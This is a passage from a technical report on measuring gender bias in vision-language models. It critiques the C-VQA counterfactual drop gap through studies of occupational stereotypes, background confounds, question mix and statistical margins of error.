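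The test doesn't always find a difference. Fraser and Kiritchenko used ten other scenes to ask whether a person was, for example, a jogger or a criminal, and none of the four models' answers differed significantly between Black and white people. But this part of the study had only 60 answers per group, so it could have missed a small effect.

Gender can be evidence about someone's job, which is one possible defence of the models. According to the US figures that Fraser and Kiritchenko used, women make up 88.9% of nurses but 40.8% of doctors. If a picture gives no other clue, guessing "nurse" for a woman in scrubs may be right more often than guessing "doctor". But a model that did this would repeatedly misidentify female doctors, and Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that perceived gender shouldn't decide the answer at all. The defence is weaker for GenderBias-VL, which shows both men and women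 in every occupation, so gender is no guide to the right answer. It doesn't apply to most C-VQA questions, because gender has no bearing on their answers.

### When the model writes freely

A forced choice between two occupations may exaggerate how much stereotypes matter in ordinary use. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, therefore used open-ended prompts. They collected over 57 million responses, using five open models and a smaller sample from GPT-4o. One prompt asked for five keywords describing the characteristics of the person in the image.

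The pictures came from a dataset that Howard, Madasu and colleagues built in *SocialCounterfactuals*. The researchers generated all the versions of a scene together, with part of the image generator's internal layout shared between them, rather than editing a finished picture. A set might show the same construction worker as 12 people, one for each combination of six races and two genders. After filtering, the dataset had 13,824 sets and 170,832 pictures. In a manual check of 100 sets that varied race and gender, 97.5% of the pictures matched their descriptions.

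To compare responses within a set, Howard, Fraser and colleagues used software that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1:

- MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

For the five-keyword prompt and the sets that varied race and gender, average MaxToxicity ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 for the open models and was 0.05 for GPT-4o. The cutoff for the worst tenth of sets ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 across the open models. GPT-4o's advantage on some pictures may come partly from refusals. It refused the five-keyword prompt for 4–6% of pictures of obese people, about five times as often as for other body types.

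These numbers are hard to interpret as a measure of gender bias. The models' replies vary between attempts, so 12 replies about the same picture would also vary in score. MaxToxicity also doesn't identify which group got the worst reply. When Howard and colleagues looked at the most extreme cases, race and body type stood out more than gender. Pictures of Black men and women made up 40–50% of the cases where a race-and-gender set produced its most toxic text, though they were a sixth of the pictures.

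Gender differences were clearer in the models' choice of words. Models used "rapper" and "jail" unusually often for Black men, and "bossy" and "sassy" for Black women. But when Howard and colleagues asked models to rate job performance from 1 to 10, they found little evidence of a difference between men and women of the same body type.

All of these studies rely on artificial pictures. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since used more realistic pictures by editing only the faces in real photographs, leaving the background and clothes unchanged.

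### What this means for the C-VQA result

The occupation tests make the C-VQA finding more believable in one respect. GenderBias-VL and PAIRS both tested InstructBLIP, the model in Zhang and colleagues' example of the two women in the water, and in both its answers depended on the person's apparent gender. So it would be wrong to assume that an end-to-end model ignores gender whenever gender is irrelevant to the question.

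But none of these tests includes a supposition, so they don't measure the counterfactual accuracies needed to calculate a drop gap. We couldn't infer those accuracies from even a strong effect of gender on plain questions. If showing a model a woman instead of a man lowered its accuracy by 10 points on both plain and counterfactual questions, the drop gap would be zero.

GenderBias-VL's main measure also leaves out the kind of bias that Zhang and colleagues describe. It detects when a model associates men with one job and women with another, but not when the model does worse on women by the same amount in both jobs. If a model gave the correct occupation 10 points less probability whenever the person was a woman, its bias would be +10 points for pilots and +10 for flight attendants, and the pair bias would be ½ × (10 − 10) = 0, a perfect score.

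It is also unclear how a stereotype would cause the mistakes in C-VQA. A stereotype could change a model's answer from "dentist" to "dental hygienist" because it favours one of the two options, but no comparable stereotype favours 3 over 5 when three people join two women in the water. Stereotypes are more likely to matter in yes/no questions, since some of these are about what a person is doing or feeling. A drop gap mostly in yes/no questions would support the stereotype explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the gender results by question type.

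## The view that gaps reflect other features of the pictures

GenderBias-VL compares two edited versions of one picture, but C-VQA compares photographs of women with different photographs of men, so the surroundings can differ too. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) argue that bias scores from real photographs often measure a model's response to the surroundings, which they call spurious features, rather than gender bias. They did not test C-VQA, but one of the four photograph collections they used, COCO-gender, has the same gender labels as the C-VQA comparison.

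### How a background can pass for gender bias

The argument starts from a causal diagram with three parts: the person's gender (G), some other feature of the picture (B) and the model's output (O). A bias test aims to measure the direct effect, G → O. But if the feature appears more often with one gender (G → B) and also affects the answer (B → O), the test also measures an indirect effect. The arrow G → B represents the habits of the people who took and collected the photographs, not an effect of gender on the scenery.

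The probability of an answer o for people of gender g is:

- p(o | g) = sum over all values b of p(o | g, b) × p(b | g)

The gap between a model's answers for men and for women depends on how the model answers for each combination of gender and feature, and on how common the feature is for each gender. Suppose that 70% of the photographs of men and 30% of those of women were taken outdoors, and that a model ignores gender but answers "yes" to "Is this person energetic?" for 80% of outdoor photographs and 40% of indoor ones. It will answer "yes" for 68% of the men and 52% of the women, a gap of 16 points that comes entirely from where the photographs were taken.

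### How photographs of men and women differ

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences by training classifiers to guess the gender label of COCO photographs from partial information. It reports the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random photograph of a woman as more "female" than a random photograph of a man. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

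| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The photograph with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The size and position of a box around the person | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0% |

A classifier can predict the gender label of the person in a picture better than chance from three numbers giving the picture's average colour. Meister and colleagues think this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups. People labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, against 13% for people labelled male. The classifier also associated skateboards, ties, snowboards and athletic scenes with men, and hair driers, handbags, teddy bears and city backgrounds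 with women.

Hirota and colleagues found similar differences in all four of their collections. They used equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their classifiers predicted the gender label correctly for 71–81% of photographs when using the objects, 58–66% when using the background and 56–68% when using the colours. Accuracy when using the lighting was close to 50% in three collections and 60% in the fourth, PHASE.

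The objects are not entirely separate from gender, though. In Hirota and colleagues' example, the detected objects include a skirt, and annotators judge gender partly by clothes.

### Changing the surroundings

To find out whether these features affect bias scores, the team altered one feature at a time and measured the bias again:

| Feature | Alteration | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
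| Colour | Random shift in hue, on a scale of 0–255 | Up to 10 | 10–20 | 10–30 |
| Lighting | Random shift in brightness, on the same scale | Up to 10 | 10–20 | 10–30 |
| Objects | Share of objects blacked out, never people | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Background | Blur radius, with the person left sharp | 10 | 25 | 40 |

Four collections, COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, supplied about 50,000 photographs, none showing several people. *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* reports that people who looked at 200 strongly altered photographs still agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time. The alterations therefore didn't work by hiding the person's gender.

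The researchers tested six generative models (VLMs that write answers): LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, InternVL-2.5, mPLUG-Owl3 and EAGLE. They asked 81 questions about personality, skills and suitable jobs, such as "Is the person in this image selfish?", with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". The bias score, YGap, is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women.

They also tested five CLIP-type models, which don't write answers. Each model ranked a gender-balanced set of photographs by how well they fitted a prompt such as "A photo of a doctor". The bias score, MaxSkew, is calculated by dividing the larger gender's share of the top 1,000 photographs by one half and taking the logarithm, so an even split scores zero.

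For both types, the researchers report the change as a percentage of the original score:

- Δ = 100 × |original score − score after alteration| ÷ |original score|

The largest changes for any model, collection and strength were:

| Altered feature | Generative models | CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 25.5% | 7.4% |
| Lighting | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| Objects | 74.2% | 25.0% |
| Background | 202.7% | 51.0% |

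Weak alterations could also have large effects. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by about 20% on average across the four collections, and the smallest CLIP model's by 16.6%. The weakest blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender by 166%, and the smallest CLIP model's score on PHASE by 43%.

Features that revealed more about gender also tended to change the scores more. The correlation was 0.54 for CLIP-type models and 0.31 for generative ones, so differences between models must also matter. The models' bias ranking could change too. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the five generative models to the second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects.

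### How far the scores really moved

The percentages are large partly because the original scores were small. The 166% change for LLaVA-OneVision was a move from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points, with more "yes" answers for women in both cases. No alteration moved any generative model's score by more than about 2.1 points. Qwen2-VL's fall in the ranking is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the three least biased models started within 0.07 points of each other.

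The scores may be small because opposite stereotypes cancel out. The supplement gives one signed score for each model and collection, covering questions about many traits and jobs. A model that favoured men as labourers and women as teachers could score near zero, and a small change in either preference would then change the score by a large percentage.

For CLIP-type models, the 43% change on PHASE was a rise in MaxSkew from 0.180 to 0.250. If MaxSkew uses the natural logarithm, the split in the top 1,000 photographs went from roughly 60:40 to 64:36.

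The direction of the changes is a bigger problem for the argument. For CLIP-type models, blurring the background raised the bias score in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, collection and strength, when it should usually have lowered the score if backgrounds were creating the appearance of gender bias. Blacking out objects lowered the score in 59 of 60. So the objects may well have been inflating the bias scores, as Hirota and colleagues suggest, while the backgrounds seem to have been masking some of the bias, possibly because a model that can't make out the background relies more on the person.

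Hirota and colleagues reason that altering a feature should barely affect the score if that feature is equally common for men and women. They derive this by assuming that the alteration leaves the overall mix of features unchanged, but blurring replaces every sharp background with a blurred one. If blurring makes the model's answers depend more on gender, its score can change even when men and women have identical backgrounds.

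The small effect of lighting supports the theory less than it seems to, because the alterations weren't equally strong. Shifting brightness by 10 units out of 255 is barely noticeable, but a blur of radius 10 removes much of the detail in a background.

Even so, the original scores don't measure gender bias alone. A score that nearly triples when the background is blurred depends heavily on which photographs the researchers used. The problem may be less severe in Girrbach and colleagues' test, which supplied the questions, because they cropped each photograph to the person. Hirota and colleagues used whole photographs to match how people normally use VLMs, as Zhang and colleagues did for C-VQA.

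### Context compared with race and gender

In *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao and Yamasaki (2025) directly compared the effects of demographic and contextual cues. They used GPT-4o to propose features that might bias a model, and selected 378 in five categories. For each feature, the image generator Stable Diffusion made five pairs of pictures from prompts that differed only in that feature, and GPT-4o wrote five questions meant to be unrelated to it. For example, one pair showed a modern and a classic interior, and the question was how environmentally conscious the residents were.

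Each model answered the same questions about both groups of five pictures, and GPT-4o judged whether the two sets of answers differed, counting refusals as answers. The consistency rate is the share of questions for which they didn't:

| Model | Demographic | Cultural | Environmental | Behavioural | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.9% | 54.5% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 49.0% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
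| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.0% | 45.5% | 41.4% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 47.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52.8% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 48.4% |

Every model was most consistent when the pictures differed in a demographic feature. Zhao and Yamasaki conclude that cultural, environmental and behavioural cues affect models' decisions more than race and gender do. The difference in consistency is clear for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 1 to 5 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B, the only model in the table that Zhang and colleagues also tested on C-VQA.

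The comparison doesn't isolate gender, since the demographic category also covers race, sexual orientation and disability. It is also hard to make fair, because changing the weather or the density of a crowd alters more of a picture than changing one person's gender, and may give the model a legitimate reason to answer differently. Two separately generated pictures can also differ in ways the prompts didn't specify, so a useful baseline would be how often the answers differ between two groups of pictures made from the same prompt. Even taken at face value, the results don't rule out substantial demographic bias, because o1's answers changed on about a third of the demographic questions.

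### Counting and yes/no questions

The same reasoning could explain the gap in C-VQA if photographs of one group make suppositions harder for models to handle. This hypothesis is untested on C-VQA, but other research makes parts of it plausible.

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, found that seven VLMs' counting was highly sensitive to the number and type of objects, their arrangement and the presence of distracting items. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that errors grew with the number of objects and with busier textures. A model that has to add 3 to the number of people in a photograph must first count them, which will be harder if they stand in a crowd, block one another from view or appear small on a distant sports field.

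Crowding would widen the drop in accuracy only if it made the counterfactual question harder by more than it did the plain count. Easier photographs, however, could produce the reported gap. Women in COCO tend to fill more of the frame, so a model might count them more accurately and have more accuracy to lose. If it kept the same share of its accuracy for both groups, the drop would be larger for women even though the model was more accurate for them on both questions.

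Familiar surroundings may help models answer the original version of a yes/no question and hurt them on the counterfactual version. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a particular object was present in a photograph. On COCO photographs that contained the object, GPT-4o-mini was right 88.0% of the time when a typical accompanying item was also there, and 67.6% when it wasn't. Such cues also led models to report objects that weren't there. Among pictures without a fire hydrant, Llama 3.2 reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

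A tennis court might similarly help a model answer "Is he playing tennis?" but mislead it when the question adds "if he had put down his racket". Since sport scenes are more common in photographs of men, this would make the drop larger for men. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for most end-to-end models, but did find a larger drop for men in neuro-symbolic ones. Whether the hypothesis predicts a larger drop for women or for men therefore depends on which features matter most and on the mix of questions in each group.

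### What sensitivity to the surroundings leaves open

A model can respond to both the background and the person's gender, so showing that the background affects its output doesn't rule out an effect of gender. In the experiments by Hirota and colleagues, most bias scores stayed far from zero after the alterations.

Tests that hold the surroundings constant suggest that gender has an effect of its own. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used pictures of the same kitchen when empty, with a man, with a woman, and with both. They compared a model's internal representation of each part of the picture with words such as "father" and "mother". The empty kitchen produced almost no gender signal. Adding a man produced a male signal where he stood, and adding a woman produced a female one. The model therefore represents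 the person's gender separately from the scene, though this doesn't prove that the signal changes its answers.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) studied models' answers in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, which was led by the same researcher as the 2025 study. They used close-up photographs of faces with little background, and matched the men and women for race and age. They presented each photograph as the user's own, then asked the model to do an unrelated task, such as writing a story about an imaginary person. All 20 models produced different stories for men and women, and the differences often followed stereotypes, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. Differences were much smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, which are closer to C-VQA because they have right answers.

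Gender can't always be separated from a picture's other features. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed a person's clothes from blue to pink in pictures that hid the person's gender, the model's internal male signal became much weaker. Colour seems to affect the model here because of what the model has learned about gender, even though colour is a spurious feature by the 2025 study's definition.

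Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection of photographs free of spurious features. Some features are too hard to label and balance, and generated pictures bring biases of their own. They advise researchers to report how much a bias score changes under alterations alongside the score itself, and they suggest a way to combine the two:

- combined score = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

Here Δ is a fraction, and α sets how much instability counts against a model. They would trust a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% over one with a bias of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. The formula gives the first model the better (lower) score only if α is above 2. With α at 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the less stable model still ranks higher. Reporting bias and Δ separately avoids having to choose α.

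Researchers could apply the same advice to the drop gap, but they would have to choose the alterations carefully. Blacking out a laptop changes the right answer to "How many laptops would there be with one more added?", and shifting the hue can change the right answer to a question about colour. Blurring only the parts of the photograph that are irrelevant to the question would leave the right answer unchanged.

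## Whether the reported gap exceeds chance and differences in the questions

Zhang and colleagues compared men and women on 717 photographs but gave no confidence intervals. The estimates below, calculated for this report from their published figures, suggest that chance alone could produce a drop gap of about 9 to 11 percentage points in a single model.

### How far chance could move the gap

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. Another sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples. The standard error matters for C-VQA because a claim of "systematic bias" is about photographs of women in general, not just the 207 in the test.

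For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n. The drop gap combines four accuracies, so if all four are independent, their squared standard errors add up:

- standard error of the drop gap = √{[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] × (1/207 + 1/510)}

Here p is the accuracy on original questions and q the accuracy on counterfactual ones, each assumed to be the same for men and women. On the counting questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a p of about 62% and a q of about 37%. These values give a standard error of 5.6 points and a 95% margin of about 11 points either way (1.96 standard errors). Including the yes/no questions raises both accuracies but barely changes the margin.

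A model's two answers about one photograph are probably correlated, since a model that counts the people correctly is more likely to get the sum right. Miller's formula for paired scores accounts for this by subtracting twice the covariance. If the correlation is 0.3, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. The margin is still 7 points in the most favourable case, where the model never gets a counterfactual question right after getting the original wrong.

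With these standard errors, a model whose accuracy is unaffected by gender would still show a drop gap of more than 5 points in either direction about a third of the time. Five points corresponds to only about ten of the 207 photographs of women.

A 15-point gap in one model would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, but chance could easily produce a 3-point gap. Zhang and colleagues gave no figures for the gap.

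### Why twelve models are not twelve tests

The best reply to this objection is that the gap appeared in most of the end-to-end models, but "most" of the twelve could mean seven or ten. If gender made no difference and the models were independent, each would have an even chance of losing more accuracy on women. Seven or more would then do so 39% of the time, and ten or more only 2% of the time.

The models' results also aren't independent, because all the models answered questions about the same photographs. Testing a thirteenth model on that set would not correct for anything unusual about the photographs.

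Many of the models also share parts. The three InstructBLIP models all start from BLIP-2 and use the same image encoder, which stays fixed during training (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023, *InstructBLIP*). Including BLIP-2, that makes four related models, and another four are versions of LLaVA. At least seven of the twelve use a version of the same language model, Vicuna.

Other research suggests that this kind of overlap matters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of 17 more recent VLMs on visual question answering overlapped so much that the models amounted to only 2 to 4 independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on text questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement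 was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

Neither study measured drop gaps, so the right correction for C-VQA is unknown. The effect could be large, though. For k models whose drop gaps have the same standard error and a correlation of r with one another:

- standard error of the average gap = standard error for one model × √{[1 + (k − 1)r]/k}

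If the result for one model has a margin of error of 9.3 points, the average of twelve independent models would have a margin of 2.7 points. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 6.8 points, and no number of additional models would bring it below 6.5. Adding photographs would reduce the margin much more than adding models.

The opposite result for neuro-symbolic models has even less support, since it comes from only two systems. If each had an even chance of losing more on men, both would do so a quarter of the time. But the two systems use different vision tools, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes in reading the picture. VisProg's question-answering tool is built on the earlier model ViLT, according to *Visual Programming* (2022), while ViperGPT sends simple queries to BLIP-2.

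### The mix of question types

A drop gap could also recur with new photographs and still have nothing to do with gender. A model that loses far more accuracy on one type of question will show a larger drop for whichever group has more questions of that type. C-VQA-Real is 37% direct counting, 27% indirect counting and 36% yes/no questions, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the mix for men and women separately.

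Suppose that the photographs of men have the benchmark's overall mix, while those of women have 47% direct counting, 27% indirect counting and 26% yes/no questions. Suppose also that each model's drop on each type is the same for both genders. The average drops would be:

| Model | Direct counting | Indirect counting | Yes/no | Average drop, men's mix | Average drop, women's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
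| ViperGPT | 12.4 | 48.4 | 66.8 | 41.7 | 36.3 |
| VisProg | 0.4 | 21.6 | 45.9 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 34.4 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.0 | 25.2 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 |

ViperGPT would lose 5.4 points more on men even if gender had no effect. Qwen-VL-Chat's average would move by only 0.4 points because its drops on the three question types are similar. The same is true of the other end-to-end models. For all twelve, moving ten percentage points of the question mix from one type to another changes the average drop by less than one point.

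The mix of question types is therefore a plausible explanation for the neuro-symbolic reversal but a poor one for the end-to-end result. It is uncertain even for the reversal, because a ten-point difference in the share of yes/no questions would be unusual with this many photographs if the types were spread at random (the 95% margin is about 8 points). For the mix to differ this much, VQAv2 workers would probably have needed to ask different types of question about photographs of men and women. That is possible, since they wrote questions about what they saw.

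### The mix of answers within a type

End-to-end models are more sensitive to differences between questions of the same type. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* notes that the original LLaVA tends to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data had few short answers. This can create a drop gap when the right answers differ between the groups.

Take the extreme case of a model that always answers "yes", and suppose that every supposition reverses the right answer. When the original answer is "yes", the model gets the original right and the counterfactual wrong. When the original answer is "no", it does the reverse. Now suppose the original answer is "yes" for 60% of the yes/no questions about women and 50% of those about men:

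- accuracy drop on women = 60% − 40% = 20 points
- accuracy drop on men = 50% − 50% = 0 points

Yes/no questions are 36% of the benchmark, so this would add about 7 points to the overall drop gap. Real models aren't this extreme, and LLaVA-1.5 should be less affected than the original LLaVA because its training included many more short answers. But a comparison that matched only the question type would not reveal the problem at all.

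Counting questions have a similar weakness. A model that just repeats the number in the supposition is usually right only when the picture contains none of the things being counted. If such questions were more common for men, the model would lose more accuracy on women.

### How starting accuracy limits the drop

A model's drop in accuracy can't be larger than its original accuracy. LLaVA-13B scores 31.2% on direct counting with or without the supposition, so its drop is zero, but it gets more than two-thirds of the counterfactual questions wrong. If its correctness on the two questions were independent, it would get only the original right on about 21% of the photographs and only the counterfactual right on another 21%. These would cancel out to a drop of zero, even though the model got the counterfactual wrong on 69% of the photographs where it got the original right.

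Low starting accuracy can hide a weakness in one gender group in the same way. If a model keeps a share s of its original accuracy in both groups, then:

- drop gap = (1 − s) × (original accuracy on women − original accuracy on men)

Qwen-VL-Chat keeps about half of its accuracy across the three question types. If it were 10 points more accurate on the original questions about women, its drop gap would therefore be about 5 points, and if it were 10 points less accurate, the gap would be about −5 points.

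Starting accuracy depends heavily on training, because the original questions come from VQAv2 and at least eight of the twelve end-to-end models had trained on that dataset. Dai and colleagues used its training questions for InstructBLIP, and *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) includes it in the second of three training stages. *MiniGPT-v2* (2023), *CogVLM* (2023) and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* list it in the training data for MiniGPT-v2, CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-1.5, respectively.

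The other four are BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and the two original LLaVA models. Zhang and colleagues used the basic pre-trained version of BLIP-2. *BLIP-2* (2023) reports that this version was trained on captioned COCO photographs but not on VQAv2 questions. According to *On the Evaluation and Refinement of Vision-Language Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2023), the final training data was about 3,500 detailed image descriptions for MiniGPT-4 and 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning examples for LLaVA.

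Averaging the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published for each model gives a clear pattern:

| Question type | Eight models that trained on VQAv2 | Four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 59.7% → 33.5% | 36.2% → 30.5% |
| Indirect counting | 61.2% → 34.6% | 40.0% → 31.5% |
| Yes/no | 84.5% → 57.7% | 65.4% → 59.1% |

The two groups of models do about equally well on counterfactual questions. Accuracy drops much more for the eight models mainly because it starts much higher. Some of the difference may come from other improvements, but training on VQAv2 clearly matters. Adding VQAv2 to the original LLaVA's training raised its score on MME, a separate test made up of yes/no questions, from 809.6 to 1,197.0. The original LLaVA was also poor at giving the short answers that such tests require, so its low starting accuracy may partly reflect the format of its replies.

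A larger drop on questions about women might mean that these eight models had learned the original questions about women better, rather than that they handled counterfactual questions about women worse. The published differences can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

### A better analysis of the same data

A researcher could remove much of this uncertainty without collecting new photographs, because Zhang and colleagues released the questions, the scripts for running most of the models and the code for scoring answers. The researcher would need to add the gender labels from Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky's dataset and save the result for each photograph, rather than only the averages.

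Each photograph gets a score of 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for neither. The drop gap is the average score for women minus the average for men. Using one score per photograph accounts for the correlation between its two answers, so there is no need to assume a value for it, such as 0.3.

The next step is to compare like with like. The researcher would sort the photographs into cells by question type and original answer, such as yes/no questions whose answer was "yes" or direct counting questions whose answer was 2. The adjusted gap is a weighted average across the cells:

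- adjusted drop gap = sum over cells of [cell's weight × (drop on women − drop on men)]

The weights must be the same for both genders, for example each cell's share of all the photographs. It would also help to match on whether the supposition adds or removes things. But the cells can't be too narrow, because there are only 207 photographs of women. If 27% of those had indirect counting questions, that would be about 56 photographs, and the margin of error on the drop gap for that type alone would be about 18 points. A regression that includes the question type and answer could use the data more efficiently. Matching the questions would still leave differences in colour, objects and background.

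The researcher could calculate the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing photographs at random with replacement, recalculating the adjusted gap, and repeating this thousands of times. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, where the formulas work well, but recommends it for more complicated measures such as this one. Each draw should keep all of a photograph's data together, including both answers from every model. The interval for the average gap across models would then reflect that the models share photographs.

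If several questions were about the same photograph, the analysis would also have to group them. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make standard errors more than three times too small. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired, grouped and bootstrap confidence intervals from the results for individual questions, so this analysis no longer requires much programming.

Some models choose their words partly at random, so their answers may change from one attempt to the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores would reduce this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making the model less random just to get steadier scores,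 because that can change the accuracy being measured.

Another useful figure is the accuracy on counterfactual questions among those whose original version the model answered correctly:

- conditional accuracy = photographs with both answers right ÷ photographs with the original right

Conditional accuracy is closer to what people mean by reasoning about a supposition, because it leaves out most of the cases where the model misread the picture. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 62% and 37% and a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 48%. But it uses only about 128 of the photographs of women, so the margin on the difference between genders is about 10 points. It can also compare unlike photographs, if the model gets only the easiest originals right for one gender but both easy and hard ones for the other. It should therefore appear alongside all four accuracies.

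Finally, the significance test has to be on the drop gap itself. A significant drop for women and a nonsignificant one for men wouldn't be enough, because the two drops could still be almost the same size. Here both drops would probably be significant anyway, since most of the models lose so much accuracy. Testing all fourteen models separately at the usual 5% threshold would also give a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent and gender had no effect. A single test of the average gap, chosen before looking at the results, would avoid this.

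### How many photographs a five-point gap would need

Even a careful analysis of the existing photographs could easily miss a moderate gap. If one model's true drop gap were 5 points, a test on 207 women and 510 men would detect it only 14% to 19% of the time. The gap would have to be about 13 to 16 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models on the same test. Adapted to a comparison between two separate groups of photographs, it becomes:

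- photographs per gender = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × V ÷ gap²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and V is the variance of the scores for individual photographs. With accuracies of 62% and 37%, V is 0.47 if the two answers are independent and 0.33 if their correlation is 0.3. Detecting a gap of 5 points, or 0.05, would take about 2,900 photographs of each gender if the answers are independent and 2,100 if they are correlated.

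Both totals are larger than the 3,144 photographs in C-VQA-Real, many of which show no people. If photographs of men still outnumbered those of women by the same ratio, the study would need about 1,400 to 2,100 photographs of women and 3,600 to 5,100 of men, or seven to ten times the present numbers.

Gender-swapped pairs would reduce the sample size needed, because both versions of a picture would share a question and most of its difficulties. If the scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, about 1,000 to 1,500 pairs would be enough.

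## Whether newer models and other tests show the same direction

No published study appears to have repeated the C-VQA gender comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Some newer studies compare models' errors on men and women but use plain questions, while others test counterfactuals without considering the gender of the people shown.

### Plain questions about men and women

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) ran the closest test, in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They mainly studied how worked examples in a prompt affect gender bias, so they first measured each model's bias without examples of people.

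They selected photographs that each showed one person and came with a question containing a gendered word, then replaced that word with a neutral one. For example, "Is the woman sitting or standing?" became "Is this person sitting or standing?" They dropped questions they couldn't reword this way and kept one question per photograph. After discarding surplus photographs of men, they had 1,056 photographs of each gender, with about five times as many women as in the C-VQA comparison. Each question also refers to the person in the photograph, whereas a C-VQA question might be about the screens on someone's desk.

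Another AI model compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1. The error is 1 minus this score, and the measure of bias is:

- error gap = average error on men − average error on women

A positive error gap means the model makes more mistakes on men. It is easy to confuse with a positive drop gap, which means the model loses more accuracy on women.

Xiang and colleagues ran this test on three models:

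| Model | Error on men | Error on women | Error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 99.0% | 99.3% | −0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 56.4% | 50.0% | 6.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% | 45.7% | 1.61 |

Xiang and colleagues don't give margins of error for these gaps, but the number of photographs sets an upper limit:

- largest 95% margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/1,056) = 4.3 points

Here 0.25 is the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have. Only Phi-3.5-vision's gap exceeds the margin, and it runs against men. The true gap for that model is probably between 2 and 11 points. Qwen3-VL's result is compatible with no gap or a small one in either direction.

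MiniCPM got 99% of the questions wrong, which left almost no room for it to do worse on one gender, so its tiny gap isn't evidence of fairness. It probably had trouble with the answer format, since two worked examples cut its error to about 42%. With two to eight examples, its error stayed at roughly 40–43% and its gap never exceeded 1.2 points in either direction.

Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 4.7 to 7.3 points higher for men in every version of the test with examples, so the gap didn't depend on one particular prompt. But all the versions used the same photographs, and another set could give a different result.

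The questions about men might also have been harder. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MiniCPM, when given examples, had a similar overall error rate but almost no gap on the same questions. Phi-3.5-vision could still be weak at something that appears more often in photographs of men, such as sports equipment.

The one clear gap comes from a model released in 2024. The newest of the three, Qwen3-VL, shows no clear gap, so these results provide little evidence that recent models answer plain questions less accurately for women.

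### Why this doesn't contradict C-VQA

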